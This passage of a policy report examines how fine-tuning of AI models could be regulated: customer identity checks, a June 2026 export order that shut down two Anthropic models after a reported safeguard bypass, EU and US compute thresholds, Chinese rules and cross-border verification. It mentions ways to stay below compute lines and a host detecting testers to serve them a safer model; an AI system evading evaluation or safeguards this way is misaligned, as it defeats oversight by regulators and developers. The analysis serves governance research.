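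Anthropic has been introducing similar checks for a few uses. According to its *Identity verification on Claude*, it asks individuals for a physical ID and possibly a live selfie, and asks organisations for a legal name, address and registration number as well.

| Step | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Personal identity | Physical government ID, sometimes a selfie | Physical government ID, sometimes a selfie |
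| Business identity | Name, address, registration or tax number, documents | Name, address, registration number |
| Beneficial owners | Not on the list of requirements | Not on the list of requirements |
| Purpose | May ask for activities or intended use | Not on the list of requirements |
| After a failure | No manual override; some customers may retry or appeal | Several attempts, then a request for help |

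Both companies can establish that a real person stands behind an account and that a registered business exists. But unlike Egan and Heim's scheme, their guides don't include a check of who owns the business, so an attacker could use a shell company represented by an honest-looking employee. OpenAI lets each person verify only one account or organisation, so a second shell company would at least need a second person. The limit also inconveniences consultants who work for several clients.

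OpenAI checks customers more strictly for cybersecurity work. Its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, which began in February 2026, gives verified defenders models that refuse fewer of their requests. In April the company announced that it was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, and added GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 fine-tuned to be more permissive about security tasks. According to OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), only customers in the highest tiers can use GPT-5.4-Cyber.

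Identity checks on AI customers are a useful precedent for fine-tuning because some customers may not need to tune a model themselves. A security company that wants a model with fewer refusals, for example, can prove who it is and rent a version that the developer has tuned and tested. The developer then has to evaluate only one altered model instead of one for every customer. This arrangement suits common needs such as malware analysis, but it doesn't suit a hospital that wants a model trained on its own records.

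Verifying a person once does not show who uses the account afterwards. According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*, OpenAI has required individual members of its trusted cyber access program to log in with a passkey stored on a physical device since September 1, 2026. This makes it much harder to break into their accounts by phishing. Members who don't comply get only ordinary access. The company also considers signals such as the health of the customer's device. A fine-tuning host could require passkeys to keep thieves from using a customer's good record, though a verified member could still lend out the account.

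It is hard to say how well these checks work, because the two companies' guides give no rates for honest customers turned away or attackers let through. One complaint, the forum post *ID Verified, Then Locked Out by OpenAI*, came from a customer who passed the identity check in August 2025 but got no access, explanation or second chance. A single post doesn't show how often this happens, but it does show that passing the identity check and gaining access are separate decisions. A legal rule would have to provide an appeal against both. It should also require hosts to publish their failure rates, as the American draft would have required cloud companies to report theirs.

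### The order that shut two models down

In June 2026 the US government unintentionally tested how well a leading laboratory could sort its customers. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on June 9. Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected partners for defensive security work. Amazon researchers then found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards, and the government learned of it.

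Anthropic received an order under export control law at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order barred the company from giving access to either model to any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could have applied for licences, but the order took effect immediately. Because the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, it disabled both models for everyone. Kahn (2026) reported the shutdown that night.

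On June 26 the Commerce Secretary exempted certain trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The law firm Mayer Brown noted in an analysis on Mondaq that the exemption covered the foreign employees of both the partners and Anthropic. The government was in effect relying on organisations it trusted instead of sorting individual users by nationality. It lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

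Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company had since trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, and had promised the government earlier access to future models and faster warnings about misuse. DW likewise reported that the government lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed to work proactively on security problems. The dispute was about what the model would do for a user, so a better safeguard did more to settle it than a better customer list could have.

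The episode is useful evidence about a KYC rule for fine-tuning, but it is easy to read too much into it. It shows that a large AI company did not know its users' nationalities, and that a ban on some customers can become a ban on all of them if a company cannot tell who is permitted. Anthropic said that hundreds of millions of people had been using the model it had to withdraw. But the company had no time to prepare, whereas the 2024 draft would have given cloud companies about a year to comply. A fine-tuning rule could also start with new jobs. A host can hold a job for two days while it checks the customer, and most customers would accept that delay, but someone in the middle of a chatbot conversation would not.

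Nationality is also harder to establish than identity. The laboratories accept driving licences, which prove identity but usually not citizenship. With a business account, the host knows the company but not necessarily each employee who logs in. One Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need internal controls on users' nationality. Requiring passports would solve part of the problem but exclude people who don't have one.

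Identity checks look much more promising for international coordination than checks on where customers come from. Two countries can both require identity checks and accept each other's results, while checks on origin require each country to treat the other's citizens as suspects. It is a separate question whether the US government can lawfully treat remote access to a model as an export. A bill that would give the Commerce Department clearer authority over remote access passed the House of Representatives in January 2026, according to Latham & Watkins.

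### Costs and gaps

Records of identity checks could help after accidental damage, although the checks do not prevent it. If a host discovers that a base model is unusually easy to damage, it can warn every customer who has tuned the model, provided it knows how to reach them.

Resellers are a more serious gap, because they stand between the host and the actual user. OpenAI says it may know less about users and their purposes when they come through another company's platform, and that access to its more permissive models may be limited there. The American draft would have made foreign resellers run their own identity checks. A cloud company with evidence that a reseller was failing to do so would have had 30 days to end the relationship. A fine-tuning rule could copy this, but if the reseller lets customers download weights, the host would also need to approve the reseller's checks before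 the first job, because ending the relationship later would not recover models already downloaded.

The checks also create new collections of sensitive data. OpenAI and Anthropic both use an outside company, Persona, to verify identities. Anthropic says that Persona holds the IDs and selfies and that Anthropic keeps no copies, which limits how many exist. But a breach at a shared verifier could expose customers of several laboratories. Some OpenAI customers have objected to giving an outside company a face scan at all. A rule could reduce the problem by letting the verifier delete the images after confirming that a customer is genuine, though investigators would lose some evidence.

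Other governments worry about how the US government would use the information. Allison and Triolo cite French experts who warned President Macron that the American plan threatened privacy and trade secrets and could reinforce American dominance. Allison and Triolo also expected allies to dislike a system in which the US government could order a cloud company to cut off a foreign customer without clear criteria, a concern that is easier to understand after June 2026.

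The proposed alternative would work for fine-tuning too. Each developer reports to its own government, and governments share selected information under criteria they have agreed. An American cloud company would only confirm that a foreign customer had made its report, without passing the contents to the US government. A French company, for example, could satisfy an American host with a confirmation from the French government. The weakness is that a government might confirm whatever its companies ask it to.

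The cost would be modest for a large host but noticeable for a small one. The Bureau of Industry and Security estimated that its draft would affect between 25 and 1,837 companies, depending on how many resellers dealt in cloud services. Nearly all the resellers in the higher figure had 500 employees or fewer. The bureau expected a manager to need about two weeks to design a programme and between half a week and two weeks for each update, plus two or three days of a lawyer's time. At the $100 an hour assumed earlier for staff, the design would cost about $8,000. A small host would need all its revenue from 67 average jobs, at the $120 each that Egler and colleagues report, to pay for the design alone.

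The draft would have let American resellers adopt a larger provider's programme, which would save most of that. Hosts in different countries could also accept each other's checks. This mutual recognition needs less trust between states than sharing customer files, because the second host learns only that the customer passed. The countries would still need to agree on how thoroughly the first host must check customers, especially their owners.

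Some customers would avoid identity checks by downloading an open-weight model. How much that matters depends on how much capability they give up. UK AISI estimated in July 2026 that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones in hacking, so checking customers who fine-tune closed models would deny an attacker roughly that much extra capability. An older open-weight model is probably good enough for writing fraudulent emails, so the checks would do almost nothing to prevent that.

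Extending the duty to companies that rent out chips, as the American draft did, would reach some of these people. Inkling's weights alone fill about 25 H100s, so an attacker who wanted to tune it would almost certainly have to rent the chips. The light check that Egan and Heim suggest for ordinary cloud customers would give investigators a name without requiring the company to inspect the customer's computing job. But a model with a few billion parameters can be tuned on a good home computer, with no company involved to make the check.

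## What existing laws require of those who modify a model

A law can regulate someone who fine-tunes a downloaded model at home only by placing a duty on that person. The European Union has a detailed rule of this kind, but it covers almost no one who fine-tunes a model. American state laws apply mainly to the original developer, and Chinese law applies to whoever offers a service to the public.

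### The European one-third criterion

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, usually the company that developed it and put it on the European market. Under the Act, fine-tuning can turn an existing model into a new one, but the Act doesn't specify when the person who did the tuning becomes the new model's provider. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) specify this. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines.

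Under the guidelines, a downstream modifier becomes a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. (Systemic risk is the Act's term for large-scale harm specific to the most capable models.) The main indicator of such a change is

C_mod > C_orig / 3

where C_mod is the compute used for the modification and C_orig the training compute of the original model. Some modifiers cannot know or estimate C_orig, because many developers keep it secret. They use a substitute. For a model with systemic risk, it is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP, the level above which the Act presumes that a model belongs in that class. For any other model, it is a third of 10²³ FLOP, the Commission's approximate lower limit for a general-purpose model.

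The one-hour job described earlier, which fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter model on 6,000 examples, took about 1.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. If the original developer trained that model on 10 trillion tokens, the original training compute, C_orig, was about 4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

| What the modifier knows | Line in FLOP | How far below the line the job falls |
|---|---|---|
| Original compute of 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 1.4 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 million times |
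| Compute unknown, model with systemic risk | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 2.6 million times |
| Compute unknown, any other model | 3.3 × 10²² | 26,000 times |

To reach the threshold in the first row, the modifier would need about 980,000 chip-hours, which would cost roughly $3 million at $3 per chip-hour. Even the long reinforcement run described earlier, which uses about 70 times the compute of the supervised job, would reach only about 1/370 of the lowest threshold.

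The substitute thresholds are usually stricter than the real ones, since each is a third of the least compute that normally puts a model in its class. A modifier of this 70-billion-parameter model who didn't know its training compute would face a threshold 42 times lower than one who did. Serious modifiers therefore have a reason to ask the developer for the figure.

It isn't obvious who counts as the modifier when a model is tuned on a hosted service. The Commission suggests in a footnote that control of the weights may be an important factor. A customer of OpenAI's tuning service never holds the weights, so OpenAI might count as the modifier. The guidelines treat the original provider's later development of a model as part of that model's life, and the provider of a model with systemic risk must assess its risks throughout that life. On this reading, a developer that sells tuning of its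 most capable models may already have to consider what the tuned versions can do. The argument is much weaker for a host that tunes other companies' open models and lets the customer download the result.

### What a modifier above the line must do

A modifier who becomes a provider has to document only the modification, including any new training data. The required copyright policy and public summary of training content cover only the new data. A modifier based outside the EU must also appoint a representative in the EU. A modifier who publishes the result under a free and open-source licence doesn't need the technical documentation or the representative, but still needs the copyright policy and the summary.

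The duties are much heavier if the original model had systemic risk, because the Commission then presumes that the modified one has it too. The modifier must notify the Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model (including by adversarial testing), reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. An open-source licence does not exempt the modifier from these duties. The law therefore requires evaluation after fine-tuning in these cases, but the requirement applies to almost no one.

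Other parts of the Act apply based on what a tuned model is for, regardless of compute. According to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), the rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment, education and critical infrastructure will apply from December 2, 2027. A company that tunes a small model to rank job applicants and sells it as a recruitment tool will then have duties that the one-third criterion doesn't impose. The EU also gave providers until December 2, 2026, to comply with a new ban on systems intended to make sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban includes systems offered without reasonable safeguards against such use. It matters for fine-tuning because many synthetic abuse images come from altered open-weight models.

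### Why the Commission let most fine-tuning go

The Commission based its approach on EU product law, which may treat a product as new after important changes to its performance, purpose or type. It expects a modification that uses more than one-third of the original model's training compute to involve a lot of new data and to change the model enough that other companies and regulators need to know. For models with systemic risk, it adds that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee the effects of such a large modification.

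It chose a relative threshold to treat large and small models alike. The compute needed to train on a given dataset grows with the number of parameters, so under a fixed threshold, training on the same 6,000 examples might exceed it for a large model but not for a small one. An earlier draft used a fixed threshold of about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, according to the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the final threshold is more than 400 times the draft one. The one-hour job would have been far below the draft threshold too.

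The threshold is high mainly for economic reasons. The European Commission explains in its published answers to questions that the vast majority of developers should be able to build on existing models without excessive regulation. It admits in the guidelines that few modifications may currently meet the threshold, which it calls "primarily forward-looking" because companies will probably use more compute for modifications in future.

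Protecting small companies is a sensible aim, but the argument about foreseeability is weaker. Emergent misalignment shows that the original developer cannot always foresee the effects of small modifications either. If modifiers should have duties because their changes are unforeseeable, the amount of compute is a poor way to identify those changes.

Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) also notes that when a modification falls below the threshold, neither the Act nor the guidelines specify who must keep the model's documentation accurate. Orrick infers that the duty stays with the original provider, except perhaps where the modifier sells the model under its own name. Because the Act doesn't require modifiers to tell the original provider what they changed, Orrick advises providers to write reporting duties, audit rights and limits on fine-tuning into their contracts. Such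 terms can work for a company with 50 business customers, but they hardly work for a published model, whose developer doesn't know who has downloaded it and would lose the open-source exemption if the licence restricted modification too much.

### Staying below a compute line

One way for a company close to the threshold to stay under it would be to split the work. Orrick points out that the guidelines don't specify whether successive modifications add up, and advises companies to track the total in case they do. If they don't, a company could train the model four times, using 10% of the original compute each time, without becoming a provider. Two companies could also use 20% each, with the second starting from the first company's modified model.

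The counting rules also let a company report less compute than it used. For a model with systemic risk, a company must count the compute it used to generate private training data, including examples it threw away. It need not count the compute used to generate publicly accessible data, so it could leave that compute out by publishing the dataset. In distillation, the compute that trained the stronger model doesn't count. Estimates may also be off by 30%, so a company that reports a modification at 30% of the original compute might have used 39%.

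This may be a minor problem, because hardly anyone is close enough to the threshold to need a way around it. The more serious objection is that a small amount of compute can change a model a great deal. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) cites a study by Davidson and colleagues of techniques for improving finished models, such as teaching them to use tools. Most of these techniques raised benchmark scores more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and many raised them more than a twentyfold increase would have. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training. A modification could therefore improve a model as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would, while using a hundredth of the original compute, and the criterion would treat it as minor.

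However, the underlying test is whether the change is significant. Compute is only an indicator of this, and the Commission promises to assess cases individually. It could try to argue that someone who strips the safeguards from a very capable model has significantly changed its systemic risk, however little compute they used. But the Commission also says in its published answers that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically" when they exceed the one-third compute threshold, and a small company could fairly say that it relied on this.

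### Enforcement and revisions since August 2026

The duties on providers have applied since August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. It can now demand information, evaluate a model itself, order a provider to reduce risks or withdraw the model, and impose fines. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

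The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 29, 2026, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set covered security, independent evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published adequate summaries of their training data. The questions about monitoring could reveal how a developer monitors customers who fine-tune its models, but both sets were aimed at providers, and a typical modifier has no provider duties.

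The Office seems to prefer persuasion. A Commission official described its approach to Soares (2026) as "constructive dialogue" (*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Civil society groups wanted the Office to use its powers early, while the Trump administration was attacking European digital rules and the fines under them. Under that kind of pressure, the Office is unlikely to start by enforcing the rules against thousands of small modifiers.

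The 2026 revisions appear to have left the one-third criterion unchanged. Mayer Brown's summary of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect on July 27, mentions no change to it. (The firm gives 2026 dates for the guidelines on general-purpose models, but the Commission's text is dated July 18, 2025.) The AI Office has also published further answers to questions, which, according to the CADE Project's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, explain that responsibility may shift with the level of modification and with operational control over the modified model. The emphasis on control is consistent with the earlier footnote about hosted services.

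The 10²⁵ threshold is more likely to change. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass it within months, and that experts and EU governments had asked for an update but the Commission had not committed to one. If the Commission raised the threshold to 10²⁶, the substitute value for modifiers would also rise tenfold. An update meant to focus the law on the most dangerous models would therefore further loosen the rules for those who modify them.

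### American state laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to foundation models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier model, so developers can't stay below the threshold by calling the last part of training "fine-tuning".

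Despite this wording, the law largely excludes people who only tune a model that is already above the compute threshold, because its definition of a frontier developer requires the person to have used, or to intend to use, that much compute. Our one-hour job would be about 80 million times too small. The law requires a frontier developer to publish a new transparency report when it deploys a substantially modified version of its model. That could cover a developer's own tuned variants, but it doesn't clearly make each customer's version a separate release.

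An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have gone further. It would have treated a fine-tuned version of a covered model as a new covered model if the tuning took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. Even that compute threshold was about 24 million times what the one-hour job used. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

New York's RAISE Act also sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million. This addressed a loophole that the European counting rules leave open, although later amendments brought the act closer to California's. Illinois's SB 315 is a similar law aimed at large frontier developers. The state laws thus count fine-tuning mainly to decide whether a developer is large enough to regulate, and do not regulate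 ordinary modifiers.

### Export law, weights and access

In January 2025, the US Commerce Department issued a rule that would have required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with exceptions for companies from close allies. The rule did not cover published weights, or closed models less capable than the best open one. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it.

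Ordinary export law still applies to weights that nobody has published. Most of them probably fall into a residual category of goods that need a licence only for embargoed countries, blacklisted buyers and certain dangerous uses. Published technology is generally exempt, but it counts as published only if it is available to the public without restrictions on passing it on. Export law can therefore cover a developer who first shares weights with a few vetted foreign partners, or a company that tunes an open model and sends the result to one foreign customer, because neither has published the weights. It can also restrict help that Americans give to foreign weapons programmes, even when the technology is public. Someone who tuned an open model for such a programme could break the law without exporting anything controlled.

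It is less clear whether access to a hosted model is an export. The regulations define an export mainly as sending an item out of the country or releasing technology to a foreign person. A foreign user of a hosted model receives answers, while the weights stay on the company's computers. Commerce Department guidance since 2009 has generally treated remote computing as a service, not an export of the machines or software behind it. On this view, the June 2026 order against Anthropic stretched the law. The House passed a bill on remote access in January, which suggests that many legislators also thought the existing authority was inadequate.

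The opposing argument is that a foreign customer who can use a model's full abilities gains most of what the weights would provide, so a control that covers only the weights is easy to avoid. The model's answers can also contain controlled technical information, and sending that abroad is an export under the ordinary definition. This second point is legally stronger, but it supports controls on particular answers more than a ban on all foreign users.

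It is disputed whether a fine-tuning service exports anything when a foreign customer can only send requests to the tuned model. But if the customer downloads the adapter or the full weights, the host has plainly sent something abroad. A government that wanted to control foreign fine-tuning could therefore begin with downloads, without having to redefine what counts as an export. It would gain little, however, where the base model is public and customers could do the same training in their own country.

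### Chinese rules for public services

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, apply to anyone who offers such a service to the public in mainland China. Providers must use data and base models from lawful sources for both pre-training and later training, which Chinese regulators call optimisation. Providers whose services could influence public opinion must also pass a security assessment and file with the authorities. The measures do not cover research or internal company use if the public has no access.

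Under this approach, the duty to file does not depend on the amount of compute used. A start-up that tunes an open model for an hour and puts it in a public chatbot may have to file, while a laboratory that uses far more compute on an unreleased model may not. An application that directly calls a model already on file can use a lighter local registration. A company that tunes the model first does not seem to qualify, because it no longer offers the model that the authorities examined.

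A 2024 technical document set out what the assessment should include. The provider keeps a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, samples at least 1,000 of them, and needs acceptable answers to at least 90%. Separate questions test whether the model refuses what it should without refusing too much else. Of the legal regimes compared here, China's comes closest to requiring evaluation after fine-tuning, but it would be a weak defence against emergent misalignment, because a model with the 6% failure rate that Betley's team measured in GPT-4o could pass. The questions also cover prohibited political content, which other states would not want in a shared standard.

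China's AI Safety Governance Framework, a non-binding document first issued in 2024, treats fine-tuning mostly as a way for security flaws in a base model to spread to models that other companies build on it. Its second version, issued in September 2025, puts more emphasis on the misuse of open models. The concern about inherited flaws complements the European rule, which sets out when a modifier has created something new. Because a tuned model can have both inherited flaws and new ones, a complete regime would need to deal with both.

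The 2023 measures apply only to generative services offered to the Chinese public, which leaves a gap in the area that most worries Western governments. They probably do not cover someone who uploads tuned weights for others to download, and they do not cover services for foreign users.

### Whom to regulate

Williams and colleagues describe the choice behind these differences. A government can regulate those who modify models, require original developers to reduce the risks of modification, or rely on voluntary guidance and tort law, which lets people sue for harm. It can also combine these approaches.

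Regulating modifiers directly lets the authorities act against a dangerous modification without waiting for the original developer, but the number of modifiers makes this difficult. Williams and colleagues note that Microsoft's OpenAI service, which permits modifications, grew from over 1,000 organisations to over 18,000 during 2023, and that Hugging Face hosted more than 900,000 models, many of them apparently modified versions of others. They fear that the cost of compliance would drive small companies out of the market or lead them to ignore the law. Modifiers may also lack the information to judge the risk, particularly if they never see the weights.

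They would therefore regulate only modifiers who are likely to raise the risk to an unacceptable level, and only where a duty on them would reduce it. A law could define this group by a specific criterion, such as compute, or a general one, such as having reason to believe that a modification is dangerous. The general criterion would cover someone who deliberately removes safeguards with an hour of computing, but not the typical victim of emergent misalignment, who has no reason to suspect that a dataset on car maintenance will make the model misaligned. Accidental damage calls for a simple test of the model that modifiers run even if they suspect nothing.

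The second approach places the duties on companies that already have safety teams. The original developer could have to test how fine-tuning affects its model, leave a safety margin for likely modifications, monitor fine-tuning jobs and revoke a customer's access. Williams and colleagues include know-your-customer checks here. One version would bar customers who had broken the rules with another model, which would require a central register. The developer could also have to prevent fine-tuning that uses more than 10% of the original training compute, or make additional checks before allowing it. For a model trained on 10 trillion tokens, our 3-million-token job falls below that threshold by a factor of about 330,000, so the threshold has the same weakness as the European one.

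Duties on the original developer work well for hosted models. Once a developer releases open weights, it can no longer monitor use or revoke access, and only the testing and the safety margin remain. Williams and colleagues also warn that developers might become too restrictive if they had to answer for everything their customers did.

Tort law doesn't require a large regulatory apparatus and can deal with harms that nobody listed in advance. A patient injured by a hospital's badly tuned model could sue regardless of any compute threshold. But the claim comes after the injury, an anonymous modifier may be impossible to find, and courts may struggle to decide whether the original developer, the modifier or the hospital caused the harm. Guidance is quicker to issue and gives companies little reason to move abroad, but it won't deter someone who wants a dangerous model.

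Williams and colleagues recommend guidance now, duties on original developers when governments regulate them, and targeted duties on modifiers if serious risks remain. That order makes sense for accidents on hosted services, but it looks too slow for very capable open models. By the time a government has seen what modifiers do with such a model, it can no longer change the terms of the model's release.

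### Where the laws overlap

| Law | Who has the main duty | Effect of a one-hour tuning job | Treatment of open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Original provider, or a modifier above one-third | None by itself | Publication allowed; no exemption from safety duties for systemic-risk models |
| California's SB 53 | Developer that uses more than 10²⁶ operations | None for an ordinary modifier | Publication allowed |
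| US export rule of January 2025 (withdrawn) | Exporter of closed weights above 10²⁶ operations | None by itself | Published weights exempt |
| China's 2023 measures | Whoever offers a public service | Can matter if the tuned model runs that service | No specific threshold for publication |

The clearest common ground is the original developer's responsibility for testing its most capable models. The EU and California both identify these models by compute, although California's threshold is ten times higher. They could agree on how to count compute while keeping different thresholds. The European Commission's counting rules would be a reasonable start, particularly if they added up the compute used in successive modifications and counted distillation in some form.

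Existing laws provide a narrower basis for requiring evaluation after tuning. China assesses services offered to the public, and the EU will regulate high-risk uses, so both accept that a company's duties can depend on how it uses a model. A shared test for tuned models that give medical advice to the public might fit both systems. None of the four laws in the table requires every tuned model to be tested.

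None of these laws includes a general requirement to check the identity of fine-tuning customers. In Europe, the Commission accepts that a developer releasing open weights can verify users before a download and still claim the open-source exemption, provided the checks do not unfairly discriminate, for example by country of origin. A developer that followed an American order to bar foreigners by nationality could therefore lose the exemption in Europe, but a check that only established the customer's identity would be compatible with it.

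Release thresholds have the least support in existing law. The EU withdraws an exemption when an open model becomes capable enough, but it doesn't prohibit publication at any fixed capability level. The American export rule, since withdrawn, never covered published weights. States that wanted a common threshold could build on the EU requirement to assess and reduce systemic risk by agreeing that the assessment must include worst-case fine-tuning before release.

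## Studies of whether compliance could be verified across borders

Governments that agreed to any of these rules, such as mandatory worst-case fine-tuning before release, would want evidence that their partners were complying. Depending on the rules, a state might have to prove that its hosts check their customers and run the agreed tests, that its developers publish no weights above the threshold, and that nobody on its territory fine-tunes models in secret.

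Most researchers who study verification have focused on the training of very large models rather than fine-tuning. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), for example, covers how to locate AI chips, confirm that nobody is using known chips for a large training run, and confirm that evaluation results are authentic. Only the work on evaluation results applies directly to fine-tuning.

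### Whether hosts check their customers

Researchers usually treat identity checks as a way to enforce limits on computing, and say little about how one state could confirm another's checks. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, compare enforcement to tax withholding, with the seller applying the rule in advance and auditors looking for violations afterwards. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, found identity checks by computing providers in two of the eight treaty proposals they compared. They leave open how the United States and China would verify each other's domestic enforcement.

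Inspectors could audit a host by comparing randomly chosen customer files with its jobs and payments. A dishonest host might alter the files before the visit. To guard against this, the host could send the inspectors a hash of each file on the day it accepted the customer. A hash is a short code computed from a file. It reveals almost nothing about the contents, but if anyone altered the file, its hash would no longer match the one the inspectors received.

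A cheaper method is to apply to the host under a false identity. If the host accepts 5% of such applications, 59 attempts give a 95% chance that at least one is accepted, by the formula used earlier for harmful answers. The agreement would have to permit these applications explicitly, since otherwise the applicants would probably be committing fraud.

Neither audits nor false applications work against a government that wants to cheat. A government issues identity documents and runs the company register, so it can give its own intelligence agency a company that passes every check. The two methods can show whether a country's hosts screen ordinary customers properly, which is good enough for a rule aimed at criminals but close to useless for one meant to restrain states.

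### Whether hosts run the agreed tests

The simplest check is for a foreign institute to repeat the test. The British and American institutes showed this is possible when they tested Kimi K3 through its developer's service, before the weights were public. With thousands of tuned models, the institute would have to draw a random sample. If a host skipped the test on 1% of its jobs, a sample of 299 would have a 95% chance of including at least one untested job. The institute would also need the host's test records for those jobs, because a harmless model would pass a repeated test whether or not the host had tested it.

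Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, point out that a dishonest company might recognise testers by their prompts or network addresses and behave differently for them. A host could, for instance, connect testers to a safer model than the one its customers use. Customers may also object to the testing. A hospital that tuned a model on patient records will not want a foreign government's laboratory to hold a copy of it. Egler and colleagues' audits showed that the best tests also need the training data.

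Secure enclaves could solve much of the privacy problem. An enclave is a protected area of a chip, designed so that even the chip's owner cannot read or change it. The host loads the encrypted model and the test into the enclave, and the chip runs the test and uses a built-in key to sign a statement linking the result to hashes of the model and the test. A foreign institute can check the signature without seeing the weights. The chip runs the calculation only once, so the overhead is small compared with that of the cryptographic proofs described below. Baker and colleagues note that some versions of these features are already common because companies want them for ordinary security.

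Verification is difficult because the host has physical control of the chip. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, reports that hardware security experts generally believe someone with unlimited physical access can defeat a chip's protections. He therefore proposes that inspectors look for physical damage afterwards. A state may also distrust chips that a rival's companies designed. One alternative in Baker and colleagues' report is a small computing cluster that both sides can physically secure. This would suit fine-tuning well. The full benchmark described earlier takes only a few chip-hours on a 70-billion-parameter model, so a modest cluster could test a great many tuned models.

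### Cryptographic proof of a result

A zero-knowledge proof would remove the need to trust the chip. It lets someone prove that they did a calculation correctly without revealing the private numbers used in it. A host could use one to prove that a model with a particular hash gave a particular answer, while keeping the weights secret.

The main obstacle is the time needed to generate proofs. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) measured a system called zkLLM on a model of 7 billion parameters. Proving one run over 1,024 tokens took 33.6 seconds, 341 times as long as the run itself. At that rate, proving all 16 million tokens of the benchmark answers would take one machine about six days, and a larger model would take longer.

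The host could also send the inspectors hashes of all its answers and prove only the ones they picked. Proving a hundred answers of 500 tokens each would take about 27 minutes. If the host had falsified 5% of its answers, the sample would have a more than 99% chance of including at least one false answer.

Some methods are faster but prove less. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes one where the host commits to the whole calculation and then reveals the values along one path through the network. Committing takes about 6 milliseconds and checking about 12. In the same paper's tests, zkLLM needed 388 seconds to prove a result and 2.4 seconds to check it. The 388 seconds and the 33.6 seconds come from different set-ups. The new method's proofs are larger than zkLLM's, at 3.4 megabytes against 183 kilobytes, but the difference hardly matters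 for a sample of a hundred answers.

Other researchers have tried to prove facts about the fine-tuning itself. *ZKPROV* (2025) proves that an answer came from a model trained on an authorised dataset, in less than a second for an 8-billion-parameter model. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) covers the LoRA training process, and can tie it to particular data and to a policy. Each training step on 2,048 tokens took 17 to 31 seconds to prove, depending on the adapter's rank, and a laptop checked the final proof in 0.2 seconds. At those speeds, the 3-million-token job would take under an hour to train but about 13 hours to prove at rank 16, and probably longer for a 70-billion-parameter model. A host could charge for such proofs in sensitive cases.

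Proofs of ordinary training are less advanced. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) estimates the computing resources needed to prove training for models of up to 13 billion parameters by adding up benchmarks of separate components, run on synthetic data. It does not include a proof of a complete training run.

Even a perfect proof shows only that one model gave certain answers, so the host could still serve a different model to customers. Inspectors could close most of this gap by also demanding proofs for a random sample of the answers customers receive. A proof also cannot show that a dataset is harmless. Someone still has to decide which datasets to authorise, and the screening tests described earlier suggest that this is the harder part.

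### Whether developers publish weights above the threshold

Kristy Loke and Stephen Casper argued in The Wire China in June 2026 that open-weight models are unusually easy for rival states to regulate together. Researchers anywhere can download the weights and check them against a standard, so the states don't have to trust each other or build special infrastructure, as they would for closed models. The United States and China already do some of this work. The American institute CAISI has tested DeepSeek's models, and a think tank affiliated with the Chinese government has evaluated 15 leading open coding models for misuse and other risks.

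The argument is convincing for a threshold based on capability. A foreign laboratory can run the agreed tests on published weights as often as it likes and repeat the worst-case fine-tuning that the developer should have done. The developer cannot recognise the testers or swap the model, because the testers have their own copy.

A compute threshold is harder to verify. Anyone can count the parameters in a published model file, but compute also depends on the number of training tokens, which the file does not record. The 70-billion-parameter model in the earlier examples took about 4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train on 10 trillion tokens. Training it on 30 trillion would have taken about 1.3 × 10²⁵, above the European threshold for systemic risk, but the file would be the same size. Inspectors would have to rely on the developer's records, as they would with a closed model.

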